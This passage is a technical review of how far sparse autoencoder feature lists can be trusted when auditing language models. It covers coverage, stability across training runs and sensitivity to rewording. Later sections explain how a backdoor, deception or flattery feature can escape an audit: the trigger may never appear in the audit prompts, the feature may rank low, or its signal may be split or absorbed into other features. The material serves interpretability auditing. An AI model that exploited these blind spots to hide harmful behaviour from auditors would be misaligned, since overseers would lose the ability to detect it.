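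Those components included reconstruction errors, which no auditor can interpret. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, the model performed very poorly, and even large sets of features could not restore its full performance. They also left the earliest layers intact, because features there tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

The circuit they labelled by hand covered much less. It was for sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". To keep the number of labels manageable, they set a high attribution threshold, which left 86 components with a faithfulness of 0.21. They could still describe a sensible procedure, in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries this information past the end of the clause, so an account of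 how a model does something can evidently be convincing when it covers only about a fifth of the model's performance.

Arora and colleagues have since eliminated most of the difference between neurons and sparse autoencoder features, using the same grammatical tasks on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons measured the output of each layer's MLP, a block of neurons, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when computing gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few as with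 sparse autoencoder features.

Some of the advantage of features in the 2024 comparison therefore came from the choice of neurons and attribution method. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), reached a compatible result on a different question. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Attribution was among the best methods in the benchmark for finding circuits.

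Two hundred neurons is still a lot to read. Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the total output score, and the researchers picked 23 of them with particularly meaningful descriptions. Steering groups of these neurons mostly had the expected effects, but the researchers did not test how well the 23 reproduce the answer by themselves. They list the large size of reasonably complete circuits as a limitation of their method.

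### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph then shows how the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the next token. The graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt and for the reconstruction errors.

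These graphs are too large to read in full, so the researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output through all possible paths and keep only the highest-ranked ones. They measure coverage with a completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness of Arora and colleagues. The score is the share of influence that comes from nodes other than errors, counting removed nodes as errors, and its ideal value is 1. For a prompt in which the model has to complete an acronym, the score was 0.58 with 27 nodes, 0.70 with 55, 0.83 with 137 and 0.87 with 236. On average, the first 27 nodes added about 2 percentage points each, and the last 99 added about 0.04 each.

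Reconstruction errors would keep the score below 1 even if no nodes were pruned. For another example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph with a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is stricter because it gives no credit to a path once it passes through an error. They also ran the model with the transcoder's features in place of its MLPs and without correcting for errors. They tested this version only on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of them. An auditor using this transcoder could therefore report coverage of 80% or 61% for one prompt, or 50% over many, depending on the measure.

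The influence score also has a problem with signs. It takes the absolute values of each node's inputs and scales them to add up to 1, so two strong inputs that cancel each other count as two strong influences. In interventions on 20 prompts, the score predicted the effect of removing a feature better than activation strength did.

Readers usually see a simplified diagram with a few groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that indicates a maths problem. Such a diagram is a reasonable way to explain a mechanism, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a model has no faults. The coverage of the full graph doesn't show how much of the behaviour the few selected features account for.

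### SAEBench and the scores for small sets

Several SAEBench tests use only a few features of a dictionary, but their results can't be read directly as coverage figures. Sparse probing picks the $k$ features whose average activations differ most between examples with and without some property, then trains a small classifier on them. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as using gender to guess a profession, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the $N$ most relevant features are set to zero. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features for one class damages the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues ran the two removal tests with sets of 5 to 500 features and focused on sets of 20, as a practical number for a person to analyse.

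*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores for a published dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. On five datasets, a classifier using one feature was right 72.2% of the time, and one using five features was right 85.2% of the time. On a larger suite of 113 datasets, with a somewhat different procedure, the figures were 76.3% and 80.0%, so using four more features added about 4 points instead of 13.

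The removal scores are lower. Removing 10 features gave a score of 0.174 for spurious correlation, and removing 500 gave 0.351. Targeted perturbation scored 0.094 with 50 features and 0.345 with 500. These scores are too unreliable to show that most of a concept lies outside the top 10 or 50 features. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, repeated the evaluation of the same dictionary with different random seeds. The score of 0.094 varied so much that two results from single runs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably different.

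Chanin also found that when many features were removed, both removal scores got worse as dictionaries trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, worse dictionaries scored higher on the spurious correlation test when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate dictionaries. Sparse probing was more reliable but, like a ranking by probe weights, it describes a classifier rather than how the language model itself uses the features.

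*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition, based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that summarised circuit coverage differently. It scored each method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes. Methods score higher if they find the most important components early, which is useful for an auditor with little time. The area is a poor guide to the end of the curve, however. In the robustness comparison, for example, the ordinary GPT-2 Small had an area of 0.87 and the robust one 0.60, even though the ordinary model needed eight times as many connections to reach 95%.

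### Keeping only the strongest neurons

The tests on grammar, names and capitals all use narrow tasks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's general ability to predict text depends on its strongest neuron activations. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model that sends each token through only some of its neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the loss by just 2.9%.

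This is good evidence that most weak activations can be removed with little harm, but it doesn't give an auditor a list of neurons to read. The surviving 7.8% are a different set on each pass, so over a long text they may include a large share of the model's neurons. A small percentage change in loss can also mean a much worse model, as the comparison between GPT-4's 98.2% and 10% showed.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a concern that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised in reply to an earlier Goodfire essay on neurons. Researchers may understand part of what a neuron does, but they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could also play another role in combination with others. The same objection applies to features that interact.

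In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a given size within a model's network that best reproduces the full model's output. In a variety of models, a small part made up mostly of early-layer components could reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens). Adding more components began a second phase of computation. A test that checks only whether the top answer stays the same would miss this second phase and any unlikely replies that depend on it.

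A list can also fail because new text needs features that never came up before. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, give a formula with a separate term for this. They run the model on a sample of text, collect every feature that is among the $K$ strongest at some point, and call this set the pool $G$. Then they let the reconstruction use only features from the pool. If $R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text and $R(h_G)$ is the loss with the restricted reconstruction, then

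$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model running on the unrestricted reconstruction, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range in which the loss can fall. The formula doesn't measure how much a missing feature matters, so it multiplies $\eta$ by the whole of $\Delta$, as if every text that needs a missing feature changed the loss by the largest possible amount.

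Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimated these terms for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The resulting limits were better than the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens, but that is a weak baseline, and a pool of every feature seen so far is much larger than any list an auditor would read. The comparison between layers is more informative. In Llama-3-8B, the later layers gave much tighter limits than the early and middle ones, partly because their dictionaries reconstructed the activations better. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made little difference.

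### What the figures have in common

The main results vary in the units they count as well as in the total:

| Model | Units and method | Task | N | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, further trained | Features by attribution | Names | 48 / 193 / 343 | 50 / 80 / 90% of attribution |
| GPT-2 Small, further trained | Features by attribution | Years | 14 / 54 / 90 | 50 / 80 / 90% of attribution |
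| GPT-2 Small | Features by activation, chosen for each prompt | Names | 1 / 10 / 20 | 25 / 84 / 95% of variance |
| GPT-2 Small | Features selective for a name | Names | 5 / 10 / 15 | 11 / 21 / 31% of variance |
| GPT-2 Small | Features selective for a name, removed | Names | 15 | 98.4% of answers still correct |
| Pythia-70M | Features and errors by attribution | Verb agreement, average | under 100 | Over 50% of performance |
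| Pythia-70M | Features and errors by attribution | Verb agreement across a clause | 86 | 21% of performance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons by RelP | Verb agreement | about 200 | Nearly all performance |
| 18-layer Anthropic model | Transcoder graph nodes by influence | One acronym | 27 / 55 / 137 / 236 | 58 / 70 / 83 / 87% of influence |
| Gemma-2-2B | Features, removed | Bias in a classifier | 10 / 500 | Score of 0.17 / 0.35 |
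| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Strongest neuron activations | General text | 7.8% of activations | Loss 2.9% higher |

Attribution on narrow tasks is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary. On the name task, 343 of the 12,288 features, less than 3%, held 90% of the attribution. But researchers chose these tasks because each has a clear right answer and an easily computed score, and none is a behaviour that an auditor would look for. Deception or flattery in long, open-ended replies may involve more features, or different ones in different conversations, and these studies have no coverage curve for such behaviours. The 197-feature core that Martin-Linares and Ling distilled from Gemma-2-2B doesn't supply this measurement either, because its 90% threshold was not a share of the model's behaviour.

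Wherever someone has measured a full curve, covering the last 10% takes many more features. This matters to an auditor because the harmful part of a behaviour could be small enough to fall within that 10%. If a model gives honest advice in 95% of its replies and slanted advice in the other 5%, features that cover 90% of the average attribution might all belong to the honest replies. Measuring coverage separately on the slanted replies would help, but only if the auditor already knows which ones they are.

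The percentages in the table don't transfer to other models. Coverage changed with the task for one dictionary, with further training for one architecture, and with the wording of the prompts for one set of features. An auditor therefore has to measure coverage on the audited model, using the replies under investigation. Attribution gives the curve with little compute. The auditor can then keep only the top $N$ features, once with the reconstruction error and once without it, and see how much of the behaviour remains. Removing those $N$ features instead shows whether the model can produce the behaviour without them. If it can, the auditor needs to rank the features again with the first $N$ switched off, because a backup feature may have almost no attribution while they are active.

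## Whether a second dictionary gives the same top features

An auditor usually reads one dictionary per layer. Training the autoencoder again on the same activations with a different seed will give a dictionary in which some of the features have different directions. The auditor's third premise is that the top-ranked features would still be the same.

### The sharing rate

To compare two dictionaries, researchers look for the closest counterpart of each feature. Let $d_j$ be the decoder direction of feature $j$ in the first dictionary, and $d'_l$ the decoder directions in the second. Feature $j$ has a match if

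$$\max_l \cos(d_j, d'_l) \ge 0.7$$

and the sharing rate is the fraction of the selected features that have a match. Chance almost never produces one, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and the rule ignores the encoder, so two matched features can still be active on somewhat different texts.

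In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features. They used a stricter rule, which paired features one to one and also compared the encoders. Delisle and Tan used the simpler rule and found that dictionaries for ten models shared 47% to 66% of their features.

An average like this hides how much recurrence varies between features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. About half the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%.

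### The most important features recur least

Important features should recur across dictionaries, because the model and its data should determine their directions more firmly. Delisle and Tan tested this in November 2026. They trained several dictionaries per model, usually five, ranked the features by ablation effect on the next-token loss, and looked for matches between runs. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with only 19 to 27 expected for 50 features picked at random. The two Gemma-2 models showed the opposite pattern, with matches for 87% and 92% of the top 50.

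The difference comes from massive activations, the enormous values that many models produce on a few tokens, often including the first. These values depend little on the text, and attention heads concentrate on the tokens that carry them. Because variance squares distances, a few such tokens can dominate it. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction, the other tokens have 0, and everything else in the activation vectors contributes a variance of 100. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, or 99% of the total. In the middle layers of the ten models, the first principal component, or PC1, held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The sharing rates for six of the models were:

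| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 10% | 6% | 39% | 62% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 10% | 5.5% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 67.5% | 39.5% | 63% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 20% | 4% | 55.5% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 100% | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 97.5% | 92% | 90% | 84% |

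### How TopK splits one direction into pieces

PC1 itself is easy to identify, but a TopK dictionary can reconstruct it in infinitely many ways. Take a token whose activation vector is $a v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along PC1 and $a$ is a large number. A single feature pointing along $v$ could reconstruct it, but so could two tilted features. Let $u$ be any unit vector perpendicular to $v$, and $\theta$ any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The two features have the directions

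$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

If each feature in the pair has an activation of $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their sideways parts cancel and their sum is exactly $a v$. The TopK loss is zero for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$, provided $K$ is at least 2, so training doesn't favour any of them. If a second run uses a sideways direction perpendicular to $u$, its features have a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$ with the first pair. At 60 degrees that is 0.25, far too low to count as a match.

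The same cancellation explains the large ablation effects. Without $d_+$, the reconstruction becomes

$$\frac{a}{2}\,v - \frac{a}{2}\tan\theta\; u$$

With $a = 1{,}000$ and $\theta = 60°$, the error along $u$ is 866, while the rest of the activation vector in the earlier example has a typical length of about 10. Removing both features would leave no error along $u$.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of them had matches. On the tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1. Doubling the dictionary's size left the number of tiles at about 64, while halving $K$ reduced it to 35.

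To test the explanation, the researchers removed the sideways part of each top-50 feature and kept its PC1 part. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, this produced 88% to 100% of the damage. Removing the sideways parts one at a time in Qwen raised the loss by a total of 5.07 nats per token, but removing all 50 together raised it by only 1.98, as expected if the parts offset one another.

Ablating a tile therefore has a real effect, but most of it comes from breaking this particular dictionary's reconstruction, so it is a poor guide to what the model uses. In GPT-2, when one model wrote the labels and another judged them, labels for the 100 most important features were no better than chance at predicting where those features were active, while labels for random features did much better. The gap was smaller when the two models swapped roles.

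Ranking features by attribution does not avoid the problem. When Delisle and Tan ranked them by gradient times activation, the top-50 sharing rate was 12.5% in GPT-2, zero in Qwen, and only 16% in Gemma-2-9B, where ranking by ablation gave 92%. They summed absolute attributions to the next-token loss over ordinary text, whereas an auditor would normally use a particular reply, or the difference between two replies. Lists made the auditor's way may be more stable, but an auditor can't assume so from Gemma's high sharing rate under ablation.

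### What 99.96% of variance explained can hide

Massive activations also distort the usual measure of reconstruction quality. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let FVU stand for the fraction of variance unexplained. The total splits into

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

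$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for a fraction $w_1 = 0.99888$ of the variance, which leaves 0.00112 outside it. The dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses a third of the variance outside PC1 (0.00037/0.00112 = 0.33), where one would expect to find most of what an auditor wants to read. GPT-2's dictionary explains 99.6% of the total variance and misses 14% of the variance outside PC1.

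### Three repairs

The most thorough fix is to remove PC1 before training. The researcher subtracts each activation vector's PC1 component, trains the autoencoder on the remainder, and adds the component back before the vector returns to the model. In the models where the top features had been less reproducible than average, this raised the top-50 sharing rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved the reconstruction, because features that had been rebuilding PC1 could represent other things. The unexplained variance outside PC1 fell by a third in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. Running Qwen on the reconstruction damaged its predictions 44% less than before.

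A second fix keeps TopK but adds a small penalty on the sum of the activations. Two features tilted by $\theta$ can reconstruct $a v$ as well as a single aligned feature, but they need a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$, which at 60 degrees is twice as much. The penalty therefore favors the aligned feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the top-50 sharing rate from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

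The penalty did not work quite as this argument suggests. The number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now learned similar ones. The penalty's strength also has to be chosen carefully, because in a separate set of GPT-2 runs with clipped gradients, the same strength left almost no features active.

The third repair requires no training. The auditor computes each feature's squared cosine similarity with PC1 and excludes features at 0.01 or above from the ranking. This excluded 0.7% to 3.9% of the live features, and the new top 50 had sharing rates of 77.5% to 96%. In GPT-2 the average ablation effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, about the same as in the dictionary trained without PC1.

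Delisle and Tan tested whether the filtered lists were also more useful. They chose five features from each top 50, copied those features' activations from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". A successful edit also had to leave the verb unchanged when only a noun other than the subject differed. With the original lists, no edits succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the filtered lists, 9% succeeded in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, about 65% succeeded with either list. Filtering therefore made the lists usable in the three models where the original lists had failed, though the rates for GPT-2 and Qwen are still low.

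Other options are to change the type of dictionary or to train it to have an order. Older dictionaries with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 features in every model tested, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, such a dictionary explained 83% of the variance with 62 active features per token, while a TopK dictionary explained 89% with 64.

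Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had recommended TopK in *Position* as the more consistent type. They reported an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between paired features of different TopK dictionaries, but a few dozen poorly matched features at the top of a ranking would barely change an average over a whole dictionary. Their theoretical argument relies on a uniqueness theorem that requires, among other conditions, a special set of $K\binom{n}{K}^2$ training examples, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary. For $K = 64$ and 16,384 features, that is more than $10^{300}$ examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a real dictionary.

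### Stable features carry most of the signal

Gerasimov and colleagues reported in June 2026 that stable features carry most of the signal, which seems to contradict this. They removed randomly chosen stable features from a GPT-2 dictionary, and separately removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

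The two studies can both be right because they chose features differently. The GPT-2 dictionary with 16,384 features had roughly 1,600 unstable ones. If about 65 of those were tiles, as in the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries of Delisle and Tan, a random sample of the unstable features would be about 4% tiles, and the rest would matter little. Removing many features at once would also remove some tiles along with others that offset them, and this does less harm than removing each one alone.

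Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. The reversal affects only the very top of the list. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features and 46% of the top 150 had a match, so about 66% of the features at ranks 51 to 150 must have had one. That is well above the 47% for the whole dictionary. Unfortunately, an auditor with little time would stop at the top 50.

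Most unstable features aren't tiles, and an auditor can often recognise them by their labels. In the GPT-2 dictionary, 39% of the labels for unstable features mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from labels alone with 88% accuracy, in a test of 100 labels that left out features of middling stability. An auditor who sees a label such as "words starting with 'Div'" should therefore doubt that another run would find the feature. A sensible label is weaker evidence that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received labels that scored well, but few recurred.

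An unstable feature may still reflect something real. If several concepts lie in a small shared subspace, different runs can produce different sets of directions that describe it about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly. A feature in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane itself was reproducible.

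The evidence is less clear for GPT-2. The unstable features of one run span a subspace that fits those of another run well, but that subspace takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap heavily. Delisle and Tan measured the overlap for a related group of features that are unusually aligned with PC1. It was 0.68 in GPT-2, where chance would give 0.59, and 0.27 in Pythia-6.9B, where chance would give 0.03. The Pythia result is much stronger evidence of shared structure.

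### How much data the features need

The amount of training data changes the features too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and both similarities exceeded 0.7. For one type of Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the fraction of features shared with the reference was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stopped changing with more data.

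These percentages can't be compared directly with the sharing rates above, because they use a stricter rule. They may also overestimate agreement between seeds. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights. Massive activations probably didn't cause the disagreement, since the researchers dropped the special first token and filtered out extremely large activations.

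When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the fraction of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Features that disappear when the text is reworded

Even with a fixed dictionary, the list can change when someone words the prompt differently. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that normally activate it. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 activating excerpts, without a label, and had it write ten similar texts. In a public dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the sampled features had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth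 or fewer.

Human judges rated 79% of 62 new texts that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for excerpts that did activate them, so poor imitations do not explain the failures. The true rate of insensitive features could be higher, because the study left out rare features and any that needed a long context.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the TopK rule. A feature just above the cutoff can fall below it after a small change in the activations. In one of the paper's GPT-2 examples, with $K = 128$, a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence but 155th on a paraphrase, so it became inactive. Rewording the text deactivated 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

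Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who chooses $K$ by reconstruction alone will tend to get less dependable rare features.

Huang and colleagues then added a training term that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their nearest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. In GPT-2, this raised the sensitivity of rare features on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555, but it made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B.

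Some dropouts are correct, since a feature for a particular word should switch off when the word is gone. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of examples, while the refusal and flattery features in the invented contract example were active on 0.4% and 0.1% of tokens. Weakly active features like the flattery one probably drop out most easily, so rewording a prompt could remove one from near the top of an attribution list.

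### Checks with one public dictionary

An auditor who can run the model but has only one dictionary can start by measuring PC1's share of the variance on the audit prompts, because that share depends on text length. In Pythia-160M, the share was 88% for 128-token texts and 33% for 2,049-token contexts, where first tokens are a smaller part of the data. If the share is large, the auditor should recompute the unexplained variance without PC1. The corrected figure was typically 2.1 times the reported one for Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries.

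The Qwen Scope dictionaries for Qwen3-8B need particular care because their makers left extremely large activations out of the training data. In the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, the corrected figure was 92 to 220 times the total when they kept those activations and about 1.03 times the total when they dropped them, which removed only 0.8% of tokens.

Next, the auditor can rank the features again without the first token and any special tokens. In GPT-2, excluding the first position from the ranking raised the top-50 sharing rate from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. This should also help in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1's share of the variance almost disappears without the first token. It would do little for Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still holds 99.7% of the variance, so the auditor needs the PC1 alignment filter there. Because the filter is purely geometric, it will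 also exclude some ordinary features, whose labels the auditor can check separately. In 768 dimensions, about one random direction in 180 would exceed the threshold.

For the features that remain, the auditor can paraphrase the audit prompts and see which features stay active. Recording how far each feature is above the TopK cutoff gives some warning of which will drop out. Many public releases also include dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer. A match in one of these is evidence that the feature isn't an accident of one training run, though it is not the same as a match across seeds.

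These checks cannot reveal a feature that this dictionary lacks but another seed would have learned. Finding such a feature requires training more dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. An auditor trying to rule out a problem should instead rank all the pooled features, because keeping only the most frequent ones would discard any feature found in a single run.

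## What a list of top features leaves out

An auditor may miss a harmful feature even with a reliable score, good coverage and a list that recurs across dictionaries, because those checks mostly concern features that were active on the audit prompts. The fourth premise is that whatever matters to the audit is in the dictionary and near the top of the list. This is false if the harmful feature never activated, if it activated but ranked low, if other features carried its signal, or if the dictionary never learned it. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

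### Features that never activate

Suppose the phrase that triggers a backdoor occurs in 1 of every 1,000 prompts of the kind the auditor uses. With 50 prompts, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$$

In 95% of such audits, the backdoor's feature never activates, so it doesn't appear anywhere on the list. A ranking by gradient alone includes inactive features, but it would mix this one with every other feature that could change the reply.

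If the trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 prompts, the auditor needs 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the trigger's frequency. Running 2,995 prompts is practical, but if a backdoor's trigger is a random password, no realistic number of ordinary prompts will contain it.

### Features that activate but rank low

Even if a larger sample includes the trigger, the harmful feature may still rank low when activations are averaged. Suppose it activates at 10 on 0.1% of tokens, while a harmless feature activates at 0.5 on 5% of them. Their means are 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the harmless feature ranks higher although it is 20 times weaker when active. With a few hundred such harmless features, the harmful one would not appear on any list short enough for a person to read. Collecting more prompts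 doesn't change this, because both averages stay the same.

Other scoring methods help only partly. If both features are as common in ordinary text as they are here, the TF-IDF-style discount gives the harmful feature 0.069 and the harmless one 0.075, so the harmless feature still ranks first. Ranking by maximum activation puts the harmful feature first, but it also promotes every feature that activated strongly on a single odd token. Averaging over only the tokens where the behaviour occurs would also work, but the auditor would need to have found the behaviour already.

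A weak feature can also miss the TopK cutoff and be set to zero, so it looks the same as a feature that did not activate at all. An auditor can catch these cases by recording the encoder's values before TopK.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A list of top features can miss a concept with a strong signal if that signal is divided among features with other labels. In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one general feature as the dictionary grows. Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. If the eleven are active on different prompts, each can be strong on its own prompts but average only about an eleventh of the single feature's activation over all of them. A deception feature that split this way could drop out of the top 100 even if its parts together would rank near the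 top.

Some concepts seem to lie along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. A compass bearing, for example, might lie on a circle. According to *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an autoencoder can slightly lower its loss by covering such a circle with many features, each active on a short arc. The result also depends on $K$, the number of features allowed to be active at once. In the artificial data of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a compact group of features represented each concept when $K$ was near 4. A smaller $K$ scattered the concept over unrelated features, and a larger $K$ activated many redundant ones.

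Labelled photographs of birds give similar results. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that groups of features matched attributes such as feather colour better than single features did, for all four types of autoencoder tested. An auditor could therefore group related features and rank the groups. One way is to group features with similar decoder directions. Grouping features that are active together is less certain, since this may happen only because their concepts tend to occur together.

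Absorption, the problem that Matryoshka training addresses, makes a general feature fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities that does not activate on Detroit, which has its own feature. Training encourages this because it lowers total activation. Let $p$ be the direction for "US city" and $c$ a perpendicular direction for what is specific to Detroit, both of length 1. Representing $p + c$ with two features takes a total activation of 2. A single feature along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only 1.41 and reconstructs the vector just as well. Under TopK, it also uses one of the $K$ places instead of two.

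*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports such a combined direction in a toy model. In an audit, a deception feature might fail to activate on deception about test results, and a feature labelled "test results" would carry the deception direction instead. The auditor would see a harmless label near the top of the list. Comparing decoder directions can reveal this. In the Detroit example, the absorbing feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general feature's.

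Hedging happens when a dictionary has room for only one of two related features, and the one it learns includes some of the other. Suppose a dictionary has one feature to represent two concepts, A and B, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A is active alone on 30% of examples, both are active on another 10%, and neither is active on the rest. If the feature points exactly along A, the average squared error is 0.1, all from omitting B. Tilting the feature 17 degrees towards B lowers the error to 0.07, so training tilts it. B still has no feature of its own, and the feature's label will probably describe A.

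Chanin and colleagues found hedging in real models too. They added one feature to an 8,192-feature dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new feature responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most along the new one's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. That feature had apparently been representing part of the missing stylesheet concept. Every dictionary they tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, showed some hedging.

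Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their first block acts like a small dictionary. Weighting each block's loss at about three quarters of the next larger block's improved several benchmark scores, but Chanin and colleagues don't expect this to remove either problem completely.

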